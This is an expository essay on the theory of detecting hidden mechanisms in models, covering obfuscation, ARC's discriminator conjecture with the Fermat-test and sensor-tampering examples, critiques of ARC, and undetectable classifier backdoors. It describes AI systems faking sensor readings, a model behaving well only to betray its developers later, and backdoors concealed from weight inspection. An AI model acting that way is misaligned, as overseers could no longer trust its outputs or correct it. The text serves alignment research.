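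In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) call the unrestricted conjecture the Black-Box Hypothesis and explain why it is hard to settle. Circuit satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any input makes a circuit output 1. With queries alone, this takes about 2ⁿ attempts in the worst case for a circuit with n input bits. If the hypothesis is true, no efficient algorithm can solve the problem from the circuit either, so proving the hypothesis would also prove P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. Searching a model for a backdoor before anyone uses it is a similar problem, because it means deciding whether any input produces the forbidden output.

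Refuting the hypothesis also looks hard. Suppose someone found an efficient method to decide from a circuit whether it outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs. Queries can't settle this without covering every input, since changing a single output changes the answer. The method could then be used to test whether a circuit C ever outputs 1. A known randomised procedure turns C into a circuit C′. If C never outputs 1, neither does C′. If C does output 1, C′ has a reasonable chance of doing so on exactly one input. The supposed method would distinguish these cases, because one is odd and zero is even, so a few repetitions would solve circuit satisfiability.

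Impagliazzo and colleagues extend this argument to other properties. They start with a small circuit for a function with many "sensitive" outputs, meaning that changing any one of them changes whether the function has the property. They combine this circuit with C′ so that the output flips wherever C′ outputs 1, and randomly shift where this happens so that the flip has a fair chance of hitting a sensitive output. If the verdict on the combined circuit differs from the verdict on the original, C must output 1 somewhere. A sufficiently strong counterexample to the hypothesis would therefore give a method for solving circuit satisfiability far faster than trying all 2ⁿ inputs, although the method would need some fixed advice for each n. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that the hypothesis is false exactly when circuit satisfiability is easy.

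In *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, Chapman and Williams (2021) still describe the original hypothesis as a major open problem, but they prove versions of it for weaker readers of the code. One such reader is a circuit with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates, which cannot compute parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s). A program can contain a string y in its code, compute the parity of y, and then behave like program P if the parity is odd and like program Q if it is even. If the circuit could detect from this code a property that P has and Q lacks, it could compute the parity of y, so it cannot detect any such property. They also prove the hypothesis for readers made of two layers of majority gates, which resemble neural networks with one hidden layer.

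These readers fail because they can't compute what an arbitrary circuit outputs on even a single given input. A discriminator with as much computing power as the predictor doesn't have this limitation, so the theorems are mainly a reason to avoid using a discriminator much shallower than the model it judges.

### Searches that stay hard with the code in hand

In some problems, a solution certainly exists and the difficulty is finding it. In any group of six people, there are three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Ramsey's theorem extends this to larger groups, so that among 2²ⁿ people there are always n who all know one another or n who are all strangers. For n = 50, that is 2¹⁰⁰ people, far too many to list, but a small circuit can describe the group by taking any two people and outputting whether they know each other.

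Finding the n people takes at least about 2^(n/2) queries. Komargodski, Naor and Yogev (2017), in *White-Box vs. Black-Box Complexity of Search Problems*, show that having the circuit does not make the search easy, provided that collision-resistant hash functions exist. These functions shorten their input, but nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The proof starts from a smaller population in which no n people are all acquainted or all strangers. A hash function assigns each member of the large population to a member of the small one, and two people in the large population know each other exactly when their assigned members do. By Ramsey's theorem, the large population contains n people who are all acquainted or all strangers. If their assigned members were all different, those members would form such a group in the small population, which has none. Two of the n people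 must therefore share an assigned member, so whoever finds the group has found two inputs with the same hash.

The circuit in this example is open to inspection and has not been obfuscated. A reader may know exactly how it works and still be unable to find the n people, because an ordinary hash function is enough to make white-box access useless for this search.

Komargodski and colleagues also construct a problem where access to code helps. Solving it with queries alone takes exponentially long, but an efficient algorithm can solve it given any circuit for the function. This result depends on no unproved assumption, so there is no general way to turn a proof that queries are insufficient into a proof that code is insufficient too. They also consider a searcher who can only make queries but has unlimited time to compute between them, measuring the number of queries relative to the size of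 the hidden program.

| Search problem | Queries only | Efficient search with the code | Few queries relative to program size, unlimited computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey groups | Hard | Hard, if collision-resistant hash functions exist | Easy |
| Constructed problem | Hard | Easy | Easy |

The last column matches the keyed hash, where the obstacle was computing time, not the number of queries. It applies only when a solution is guaranteed. The lock is a tiny program, but someone who doesn't know whether she has the lock or the dummy may need up to 2¹²⁸ queries to find the lock's one special input, however much she computes.

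Every question so far has been about a property of the function itself, namely whether, how often, or on which inputs it outputs 1. Why a particular input gives 1 is not such a property. The hashed function f and its swapped version f′ give the same output on every input but for opposite reasons, so no property of the function can distinguish them. Detecting the mechanism therefore depends on how much of the program's construction is still visible in its code.

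### What indistinguishability obfuscation erases

After ruling out the virtual black box, Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An iO obfuscator must still preserve the function. It must also ensure that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient program can tell their obfuscated versions apart noticeably better than by guessing. The proof with the lock and tester does not apply to iO, because this guarantee covers only circuits that agree on every input, and the lock and the dummy differ on α.

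Two programs can give the same output on every whole number x but compute it differently. Suppose the first outputs 1 if x is even or divisible by 3, and the second divides x by 6 and outputs 1 if the remainder is 2 or 3, or if it is 0 or 4. Both output 1 on 8 and on 10. The first does so because both numbers are even, while the second does so for different reasons, since 8 leaves a remainder of 2, which meets its first condition, and 10 leaves a remainder of 4, which meets its second.

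Suppose we add idle gates to the smaller program until the two are the same size, choose one by a coin toss, and obfuscate it. A discriminator receives the obfuscated program and must classify whether 8 and 10 gave 1 for the same reason. If it outputs "same" with probability p for the even-number program, then under iO it must also output "same" with probability almost exactly p for the other. It is therefore correct with probability p in the first case and about 1 − p in the second, so its average accuracy is about one half.

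The same argument applies to the hashed function. Suppose we pad f to the size of f′, choose one of the two by a coin toss, and apply iO. A discriminator that could read y and z from the plain code now does no better than chance at naming the reason, even though it has the full obfuscated code and can record every intermediate value. The argument uses only the fact that f and f′ have the same outputs, so it would hold even if the hash scrambled nothing.

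One version of iO is easy to describe but takes too long to run. It lists all circuits of the same size as C in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of equal size therefore produce the same output, and even a reader with unlimited time could not tell which one went in. An efficient obfuscator only has to hide the difference from efficient readers, so its output may still contain a trace of the original circuit that someone with enough time could find.

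Barak and colleagues prove that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) hides the difference between two programs as well as any other obfuscator, provided the programs are padded. Suppose another obfuscator O′ hides a secret in a circuit C. If C is padded to the size of O′(C), the two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, so no efficient algorithm can tell them apart after iO. Anyone who has O′(C) can apply iO to it efficiently, so the result reveals nothing that they couldn't have learned from O′(C). Applying iO to the padded C therefore hides the secret as well as O′ does.

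For years, every proposed iO construction depended on an assumption invented for the purpose, and researchers broke several of these assumptions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave a construction based on four assumptions with longer histories. One is learning with errors, the assumption that no efficient algorithm can distinguish many linear equations in secret numbers, each with a small random error in its answer, from random data. Without the errors, anyone could solve the equations with school algebra. Another, learning parity with noise, is similar, but only a small share of the answers are wrong, and those can be wrong by any amount.

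Another of the four assumptions concerns algebraic structures called groups, in which it is easy to raise an element g to a power but hard to find the power from the result. An observer who sees gˣ and gʸ must be unable to tell gˣʸ from a random element, even though an extra operation can combine elements from two of the groups. The remaining assumption is that a pseudorandom generator exists in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of the seed's bits. Jain and colleagues need all four assumptions to hold even against attackers that run for considerably longer than polynomial time.

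A large quantum computer would break the assumption about groups. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) describes the existence of iO that is safe from quantum computers as the main open question in the field. The candidates built on lattices, the area of mathematics behind learning with errors, still depend on non-standard assumptions, many of which researchers have broken. Jain and colleagues' theorem also guarantees only that the obfuscated circuit is polynomially larger. That increase can still be enormous, so the theorem does not establish that obfuscating a neural network with billions of weights would be practical.

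### An obfuscated "A or B"

Christiano considered obfuscation while looking for counterexamples to his hope that distinct mechanisms always have an efficient discriminator. His example starts from a circuit C₀ that outputs 1 when A(x) = 1 or B(x) = 1, where A and B are two unrelated tests. In the SmartVault, A could be "the diamond is in place" and B "someone has tampered with the camera". C is an obfuscated version of C₀. Given an input x for which C(x) = 1, the discriminator must determine whether A or B was responsible.

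A program with A and B written into it is an efficient discriminator. It runs both on x and reports which one gives 1, taking about as long as C₀ and less time than C. But someone who has only C cannot easily write this program, because they would first have to undo the obfuscation. How hard that is depends on the circuit. When C₀ has other versions that divide the same outputs between A and B differently, as the two programs with remainders did, iO hides which version was obfuscated. But if only one division is plausible, a reader may be able to guess it from behaviour alone, which no obfuscator can prevent.

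Christiano did not count this as a counterexample, because he hoped only that a discriminator exists. The commenter who distinguished this from the claim that a single method can produce a discriminator for any model pointed out that only a method is useful in practice. But the commenter thought existence was the minimum needed for detecting sensor tampering, because if no algorithm can recognise tampering, no method can produce one that does.

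Christiano agreed that the eventual goal was a method for finding discriminators, but he had reasons to first study whether they always exist. He thought that if they sometimes don't, researchers should be able to find an example. That possibility was also his main reason for doubting that a method could work even with advice about the model. A proof that discriminators always exist might suggest how to find them.

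He also made the stronger claim that the discriminator should exist and take roughly no more bits to write down than the circuit it judges. He argued that the obfuscated "A or B" meets this condition because C has to contain the obfuscation's secret key as well as some form of A and B, while the discriminator needs only A and B. If A and B take 10,000 bits each and the obfuscated circuit takes a million, the discriminator takes little more than 20,000.

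An extreme case shows what this claim assumes. Let A be the test "the first bit of Hₖ(x) is 0" and B the test "the first bit of Hₖ(x) is 1", where Hₖ is a pseudorandom function with secret key k. One of them is always true, so C₀ always outputs 1, and the discriminator needs k to tell which one. After iO, C₀ is indistinguishable from an obfuscated, padded program that prints 1 and never contained k. If an efficient reader could use C₀'s obfuscated code to predict whether A or B held on a new input, it could do so equally well from the obfuscated print program. It would then be predicting a pseudorandom function without any information about k, which no efficient reader can do.

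The slow obfuscator outputs the first equivalent circuit in alphabetical order. This circuit contains no key, so a discriminator for A and B would take more bits than the circuit itself. But the circuit doesn't run either test, and it is hard to see in what sense it outputs 1 because of A. Christiano's claim about size holds if a mechanism has to be present in the circuit's own computation, but fails if it is enough that the programmer had two reasons in mind.

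### Whether the secret comes free with training

Even a very short program can be infeasible to find, as with the hashed function's 128-bit key, so Christiano also wanted the discriminator to be no harder to learn than f. For the obfuscated circuit, he argued that the readable form is just as easy to find as the obfuscated one, so if gradient descent can find C, it can also find A and B.

The argument is convincing for circuits produced by an obfuscator. An obfuscator takes the readable circuit as its input, so whoever made C this way already had A and B and could build the discriminator with almost no extra work. If a training process somehow worked the same way, we could have it write A and B into the discriminator when it wrote C into the predictor.

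Gradient descent, however, changes millions of weights a little at a time, and it may arrive at a tangled network without starting from or passing through a clean version of A and B. The secret that Christiano wants to share would then never have existed in a separate form. The discriminator could still start from a copy of the predictor's weights, which would give it everything the predictor had learned, but it would also have to learn how to use those weights for a different task.

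The two programs also get different feedback. Training corrects f whenever its output is wrong, which leads it to whatever secret it needs. A discriminator would need feedback on why f gave its output. In ARC's setting it has no labelled examples of B, and if A and B give the same output, feedback on f's outputs does not distinguish between them. A discriminator can therefore be harder to train than f even if it needs fewer bits and receives a full copy of f.

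This doesn't refute Christiano's claim. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces networks whose mechanisms are as hard to separate as an obfuscated circuit's, and the cryptographic constructions all involve someone deliberately hiding something. But the "A or B" circuit supports the claim only for secrets that the makers of f already have in usable form.

### When someone else trained the model

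Suppose a company buys a trained model and receives only its weights. The seller wrote A and B, combined them, and obfuscated the result. A discriminator still exists and is still shorter than the model, but the seller has it. The buyer's own training process never discovered the secret, so a discriminator can't get it from that process. The buyer must find the discriminator from the weights alone, which obfuscation can make infeasible.

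Christiano's reason for setting obfuscated circuits aside therefore does not cover this buyer. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) later studied a game with a rule closer to hers. An attacker modifies a function, and the defender must recognise the trigger without the attacker's secrets. The paper proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can succeed for all polynomial-size circuits. Obfuscation can also hide a backdoor in a classifier from people who inspect its weights.

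The buyer could ask the seller for the training data, the code and the random numbers, and repeat the training. If she gets exactly the same weights, she knows that this training run produced them and that the seller did not obfuscate them afterwards. But repeating the run costs about as much as training the model herself, and the seller may still have doctored the data.

An attacker can hide fewer kinds of mechanism by doctoring training data than by doctoring weights. If the buyer trains the model herself on data from a stranger, any hidden mechanism must be one that her own training can find. Efficient training cannot learn a pseudorandom function from examples, so the stranger cannot plant a trigger rule that depends on one through examples alone. He can plant the small yellow square on a road sign, because gradient descent easily learns to respond to it. Christiano's argument is somewhat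 stronger in this case, since a discriminator trained on the same data has the same chance to learn about the square. But the discriminator would still have to work out that the pictures with the square show a different reason for the output, and the stranger will not have labelled them.

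## Primes and Carmichael numbers under the Fermat test

Christiano considers an example from ordinary arithmetic the hardest he has. Unlike the hashed function and the obfuscated circuit, it involves no deliberate scrambling of the computation.

A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Cryptographic software needs primes hundreds of digits long, and checking numbers that large for divisors one at a time would take far too long. The Fermat test is a faster way to check a number n. It raises a random whole number a below n (the base) to the power n and divides the result by n. The number n passes if the remainder is a, written aⁿ = a (mod n). For example, 7 passes with a = 3, because 3⁷ = 2,187 = 312 × 7 + 3. The number 15 fails with a = 2, because 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8.

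The test is fast because a program can compute large powers by repeated squaring, keeping only the remainder after each step. Testing a 300-digit number takes at most about 2,000 multiplications.

### Why primes pass

Multiplying each of the numbers 1 to 6 by 3 and taking remainders on division by 7 gives 3, 6, 2, 5, 1 and 4, the same six numbers in a different order. The product of the six multiples therefore has the same remainder as the product of the original numbers, so 3⁶ × 6! = 6! (mod 7), where 6! is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6. Since 7 is prime, it shares no factor with 6!, and we can cancel 6! from both sides to get 3⁶ = 1 (mod 7). Multiplying by 3 again gives 3⁷ = 3 (mod 7).

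The same argument gives aᵖ⁻¹ = 1 (mod p) for any prime p and any a that p does not divide. If p divides a, aᵖ and a both leave a remainder of 0, so a prime passes at every base.

Most composite numbers fail quickly. A few pass at some bases by chance, such as 341 = 11 × 31, which passes with a = 2. It fails with a = 3, because dividing 3^341 by 341 leaves a remainder of 168 instead of 3. A number like this usually fails at a second random base.

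### Why 561 passes too

The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes the Fermat test for every base a. If 3 does not divide a, then a² = 1 (mod 3) by the argument for primes. Since 2 divides 560, a⁵⁶⁰ is a power of a², so a⁵⁶⁰ = 1 (mod 3) and a⁵⁶¹ = a (mod 3). If 3 divides a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a are both 0 (mod 3). The same reasoning works for 11, starting from a¹⁰ = 1 (mod 11), and for 17, starting from a¹⁶ = 1 (mod 17), because 10 and 16 also divide 560. So a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder on division by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore by 561.

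Composite numbers that pass at every base are called Carmichael numbers. A composite number n is a Carmichael number exactly when no prime divides n twice and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides n. Christiano's post for the Alignment Research Center gives only the second condition, which is not sufficient because 9 meets it (2 divides 8) but fails the test at base 2.

A prime n meets the condition on p − 1 trivially, since its only prime divisor is n itself. A Carmichael number meets it because n − 1 happens to have many divisors, including the required ones. Christiano therefore counts these as two different mechanisms. He sees the test as an attempt to detect the factors of n, and for a Carmichael number so much cancels that the test doesn't detect them.

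In reply to a comment, he explained his claim that a pass usually happens *because* n is prime. Among numbers with about 100 digits, roughly one in 230 is prime, and roughly the same fraction passes. He knows of no way to argue for this pass rate without first working out how common primes are. He is willing to call a property of the input the reason for f's output if every argument for how often f outputs 1 has to rely on that property.

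Below 10,000 there are 1,229 primes and only seven Carmichael numbers, so someone who tests numbers at random may never notice the exceptions, but a search can still find them. Suppose an AI system uses the Fermat test to define primes and looks for one whose digits add up to 12. No such prime exists, because any number with that digit sum is divisible by 3. If the system tries 2, 3, 4 and so on, the first number it accepts is 561. Christiano's worry about sensor tampering has the same form. A planner adds a requirement that is hard to meet honestly, and the search returns one of the rare cases that pass for the wrong reason.

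Both 561 and the prime 563 pass at every base, so a discriminator cannot tell them apart from any number of test results. The discriminator also receives the number itself, which determines its factors. Trial division quickly finds the factors of 561, but factoring a product of three 100-digit primes is infeasible, so an efficient discriminator has to work without the factors.

### A square root that no prime allows

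The Miller–Rabin test can tell Carmichael numbers from primes. To test a number n, it first halves n − 1 until the result is odd. For n = 561, the halving goes from 560 to 280, 140, 70 and 35. The test then computes a³⁵ modulo 561 for a chosen base a and squares the result repeatedly. With a = 2, the remainders at exponents 35, 70, 140 and 280 are 263, 166, 67 and 1.

The step from 67 to 1 shows that 561 is composite. It makes 67 a square root of 1 modulo 561, since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, but a prime p has only two such roots, 1 and p − 1. If x² leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, then p divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), and because p is prime it must divide one of the factors. 561 divides 66 × 68 without dividing either number, because its factor 33 divides 66 and its factor 17 divides 68. In this case the test also gives a factorisation, 561 = 33 × 17.

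For the prime 563, halving 562 once gives 281. Dividing 2^281 by 563 leaves a remainder of 562, which is congruent to −1 modulo 563. Squaring it gives 1 modulo 563, as it must for a prime.

In the Miller-Rabin test, some bases fail to expose a composite number. For 561, only 10 of the 560 possible bases fail, and for any odd composite number at least three-quarters succeed. The chance that twenty random bases all fail is therefore less than one in a trillion.

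Whether a reader with white-box access to the Fermat test sees the suspicious 67 depends on how the programmer arranged the multiplications. One standard method builds up the exponent from its leading binary digit, passing through 1, 2, 4, 8, 17, 35, 70, 140 and 280 on the way to 561, so 67 and 1 appear in succession. Another squares 2 repeatedly and multiplies together the powers with exponents 1, 16, 32 and 512. Its running product goes from 2 to 359 to 512 and back to 2, and no square root of 1 appears anywhere. Even with the first method, a reader would have to know that square roots of 1 matter. The record of the computation has no variable for "prime" that a discriminator could read directly, the way it could read y and z in the hashed function.

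### A test with polynomials

A second discriminator replaces the number a with a + X, where X is a symbol with no assigned value. Expanding (a + X)³ gives a³ + 3a²X + 3aX² + X³. Modulo 3, the middle terms vanish because their coefficients are multiples of 3, and a³ equals a, which leaves a + X³. Similarly, for any prime n, the middle coefficients are multiples of n and aⁿ = a (mod n), so (a + X)ⁿ = a + Xⁿ (mod n). This fails for composite n. For example, the coefficient of X³ in (1 + X)⁵⁶¹ leaves a remainder of 187, rather than 0, when divided by 561.

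The polynomial has n + 1 terms, which is far too many when n has hundreds of digits. The randomised AKS test (named after Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena, whose original version uses no random choices) sets Xʳ = 1 for some small r. Exponents then wrap around after r − 1, so no polynomial has more than r terms. With r = 3, (1 + X)⁵⁶¹ equals 374 + 375X + 375X² (mod 561). The rule for primes would give 1 + X⁵⁶¹ = 2, so 561 fails the test. For 563, both sides equal 1 + X².

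### Could a program have found the stronger test?

The Fermat test is therefore not a counterexample to the hope that discriminators exist. Christiano keeps returning to it because a discriminator that exists may still be hard to find, as with obfuscated circuits. He imagines a world in which gradient descent finds the Fermat test but no known algorithm can learn a better test.

Miller–Rabin and AKS both resemble the Fermat test, but he sees no obvious automatic way to turn the Fermat test into either of them. Miller–Rabin needs an additional fact about square roots, and AKS needs one about the coefficients of a polynomial. Both are somewhat more complicated than the Fermat test, so learning one from scratch might be much harder than learning the Fermat test was.

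He would be satisfied with a short instruction for changing the existing program, such as one to randomize certain parts of it. If the instruction took fewer parameters than the Fermat test, a search that could find the test could plausibly find the instruction too. He thinks this might work for AKS, which puts an unspecified symbol where the Fermat test has a number. He still would not consider the matter settled, because gradient descent may find one of two equally short programs much more easily than the other.

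He is doubtful because people had the Fermat test for many years before anyone had a robust primality test. He calls it "a tall order" for a general recipe for extending tests to have produced, without using any facts about numbers, a discovery that mathematicians made only in the 1970s.

In the comments he required that any advice such a recipe uses about the model be shorter than the model and the explanation of its usual mechanism combined. Given the Fermat test and suitable advice, the recipe should return a correct test for primes. He chose this example because it looks the most hopeless, and success here would make him noticeably more optimistic about the general case. He also wanted to explore the possibility that primes and Carmichael numbers are not really distinct mechanisms, in some precise sense that would not apply to sensor tampering.

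### A determinant that is zero for two reasons

Sometimes the short instruction does exist. The determinant of a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. Let f output 1 when the determinant is zero. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (5, 0) has determinant 3 × 0 − 0 × 5 = 0, and it would still be 0 if any other numbers replaced 3 and 5, because both products contain a zero. The matrix with rows (2, 3) and (4, 6) has no zeros, but its two products cancel, giving 12 − 12 = 0.

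Replacing only the nonzero entries with random nonzero numbers and recomputing the determinant tells the cases apart. The first matrix might become (8, 0) and (1, 0), whose determinant is still zero. The second might become (5, 1) and (2, 7), whose determinant is 33. A new cancellation is possible but rare. If the arithmetic uses remainders on division by 101, a matrix with four nonzero entries has a 1 in 100 chance of cancelling on each redraw, because once three entries are fixed, only one of the 100 possible values of the fourth gives zero.

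Christiano's version uses large matrices with mostly zero entries. A perfect matching is a choice of one nonzero entry from each row that uses no column twice. If there isn't one, the pattern of zeros forces the determinant to be zero. If there is one, the determinant of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, computed modulo a prime near one billion, is still zero at most about once in a million redraws of the nonzero entries.

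This discriminator reruns the original determinant program, changing only the input. It needs no new theorem about the particular matrix, and the instruction "redraw the nonzero entries" is very short. Christiano also finds the example unsettling. A nonzero determinant proves that a perfect matching exists but doesn't show where it is, so a hidden structure can control a program's output without appearing explicitly in the computation.

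### The conjecture and what depends on it

Christiano conjectured that an efficient program can distinguish any pair of sufficiently distinct mechanisms. He gave a sufficient formal version of this conjecture only about a 20% chance of being true, partly because of examples like these. One argument for the conjecture is that it seems odd for a structure inside a circuit to affect the output and yet be undetectable. Primality and determinants weaken this argument, since in both a structure affects the output while staying implicit.

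He wrote in an earlier post for the Alignment Research Center that if no efficient program can tell good actions from tampering, even perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations would not produce an honest reporter. Similarly, if there were no efficient test for primes, training a network on a billion correctly labelled numbers could not produce one.

Other approaches to alignment would run into the same obstacle. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and in amplification, people with AI help break large questions into smaller ones. Both are meant to produce reasoning that people can check. If the best plans come from an opaque predictor whose mechanisms nobody can separate, developers must either trust it anyway or do without it. Doing without it may avoid tampering, but the resulting systems might not be able to compete with less cautious ones. Recursive reward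 modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of other AI systems, could still succeed if people and their assistants made the sensors hard enough to attack. Christiano finds that quite plausible, though it would require further assumptions about the world.

He considers some fallbacks in his post for the Alignment Research Center. People could install so many independent sensors that protecting the diamond is easier than faking it. The sensors would only have to help people decide whether a recorded set of actions might be tampering, not detect every attack. People could then reject anything doubtful. He finds this frightening because the most capable AI systems would all "want" to tamper, and only the balance of physical power would prevent them.

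A weaker requirement is that nobody can tamper by accident. A system that proposes tampering would then have to be aiming at it, and people might detect that aim even if the predictor's forecast looks the same with or without tampering. Christiano notes that the primality example does not easily translate to this setting. He also suggests checking whether an AI system has a detailed mechanical understanding of what it predicts. Being prime, he writes, is "more like a raw fact about the world" with little internal structure, and a model that understands people and cameras in mechanical detail may never be in the position of the Fermat test.

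### Is this only a lack of capability?

One commenter argued that the Fermat test illustrates a lack of capability and has nothing to do with alignment. If someone tampers with the sensors by "etheric interference", a method unknown to people and absent from the training data, the AI system has no data from which to learn the difference between tampered and normal readings, so it cannot represent that difference. In the commenter's view, the remedy is to catch an instance and train on it, as with any other gap in a model's knowledge. If the AI system itself is tampering, it can hardly use a method it does not know.

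Christiano replied that etheric interference does not worry him, because a system that cannot predict an effect cannot choose actions to produce it. But an AI system that runs the Fermat test can predict that a Carmichael number will look prime. It can try random numbers until one passes, and in the same way it can try actions until it finds one that it predicts will look good. The dangerous cases are those where the predictor's ordinary methods correctly forecast that tampering will succeed but do not mark it as tampering.

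The commenter accepted the distinction but thought it made the remedy a tautology, because training a system to separate two cases requires something that separates them. Christiano thought there was more to work on. People can separate primes from Carmichael numbers and have clean labelled data to specify which of the two they want, but they lack an automatic way to get from the data to the test. He admitted that he had only "a single lame example of the phenomenon" and that it feels very unlike sensor tampering. Both agreed that a predictor of the real world with this property would be bizarre and that it should be possible to rule one out.

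He answers the claim that the system could not exploit what it does not understand, but he does not say how often such cases arise. The commenter's doubt is reasonable here, because a model of a burglary presumably must follow causes and effects, and a simulation that does so would ordinarily contain different events for a safe diamond and a faked picture.

### Criticism from a former ARC researcher

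A theorist who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 later published a long account of why he came to doubt its programme. He thinks the ambitious version has roughly no chance of working, and reports that his colleagues usually put the chance at 10–20%.

Some of the critic's objections would stand even if every pair of mechanisms were distinguishable. Suppose no trusted example involves nanobots. A robber sends a swarm of them to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond is safe, but for a reason unlike any in the trusted data, so a discriminator that flags new mechanisms would raise a false alarm. He suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill might trigger one. His colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases, and he concedes that the disagreement is hard to settle while nobody has an algorithm to try.

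The opposite error is also possible. A model that behaves well only because good behaviour will bring it power later may one day betray its developers for the same reason. Described this way, the betrayal involves no new mechanism. Such objections concern whether the conjecture is sufficient, whereas the Fermat test is relevant to whether the conjecture's discriminators can be found.

ARC's answer to false alarms relied on tampering being fragile. If an AI system fakes the pictures on two cameras and someone removes half of its actions, one camera may show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. Removing half of an honest plan may lose the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. The critic likes this idea but describes two cases where it could fail. If a robber attacks both cameras and the AI system defends both, removing half of the defence also makes the pictures disagree, so honest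 work looks like tampering. If the AI system hires people to do the tampering, removing part of the plan may mean nobody gets hired, and the pictures still agree.

He worried most about explanations. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the network explains those events. Anyone explaining the model therefore has to take some such facts as given. But if they take too many as given, they might include "the model behaves well when asked to" and never examine why it does.

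Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC's view had changed. ARC had once expected to take some facts about computations as given, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system and to take only facts about outside data as given, preferring simple ones. "The model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should not take it as given. He says ARC has not yet tested this on real-world data.

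*Returning to ARC* considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. It gives less than even odds to a riskier bet, that finding an explanation for a neural network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training. It gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's work obsolete.

### A related conjecture with an exact statement

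Researchers have tried to prove, refute and extend a formal version of the belief that every phenomenon has an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, people would expect to find out why.

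The formal version concerns reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. A circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of these would have one chance in 1,024 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. The chance that none does is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have no such inputs for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

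The conjecture is that some efficient checker can recognise such reasons in circuits of every size. Whenever a circuit has the property, some reasonably short hint must make the checker accept it. For 99% of random circuits, no hint may make the checker accept. Raising 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, roughly the claim that whenever a puzzle of a very general kind has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists expect that claim to be false.

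The critic's own candidate for a coincidence without a reason is the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture is that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for why it should hold.

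ARC's formal conjecture is about explaining a property of a whole circuit, so a proof of it would not provide a discriminator for single inputs. For example, the Fermat test's pass rate has a short explanation (most numbers that pass are prime), but checking whether a particular n passes because it is prime required a further discovery.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under an additional assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger forms. In *refuting NCP*, awestover looked for counterexamples to earlier wordings and predicts that the principle holds for many compressible systems but fails in general. A later edit to the post marks its examples as not counting.

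*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) moved the question from reversible circuits to neural networks. Some random networks give nearly the same output on every input, so an apparent coincidence in them would not be surprising. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that very wide random networks give nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when their activation function, the rule each artificial neuron applies to its total input, is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition only after one subtracts its average of about 0.4.

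For such a network with 2n input bits and n outputs, the coincidence would be that every input gives at least one positive output. A random network should have about 2ⁿ exceptions, since each of the 2²ⁿ inputs has one chance in 2ⁿ of making all n outputs negative. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk he published in December 2025, Aaronson doubts that a network without exceptions must have a reason that anyone could check. He suspects that a typical network without exceptions would have the property for "some totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". He said that he and Dunbar had not settled the conjecture and had only established which random networks it makes sense to ask about.

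## Classifiers with a hidden backdoor, tested by queries and by reading the weights

A company that buys a trained model from a stranger must decide whether it contains a backdoor before anyone has triggered it, so there is no suspicious input to examine. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on old applications it withheld from the firm. But the firm may have built in a way to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, and may plan to sell this service to applicants. The old applications don't contain the change, so the test doesn't reveal the backdoor.

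Goldwasser and colleagues define precisely what it means for a backdoor to be undetectable and prove that some backdoors meet the definition, assuming that certain problems used in cryptography are hard. Earlier researchers often called a backdoor undetectable because existing detectors had missed it, so a better detector might still have found it.

### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares two training procedures. An honest trainer uses Train, which takes data and returns a classifier h that outputs 1 or −1. A dishonest trainer uses Backdoor, which takes the same data and returns a classifier ĥ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into an input x′ for which ĥ gives the opposite answer, ĥ(x′) = −ĥ(x). The new input must be within a fixed distance of x, such as a limited number of changed entries.

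A detector A receives either h or ĥ and must say which procedure produced it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient A, the difference

Pr[A answers "backdoored" when given ĥ] − Pr[A answers "backdoored" when given h]

is negligible, as in the definition of computational indistinguishability. For black-box undetectability, A can only query the classifier. For white-box undetectability, A receives its complete description, including every weight.

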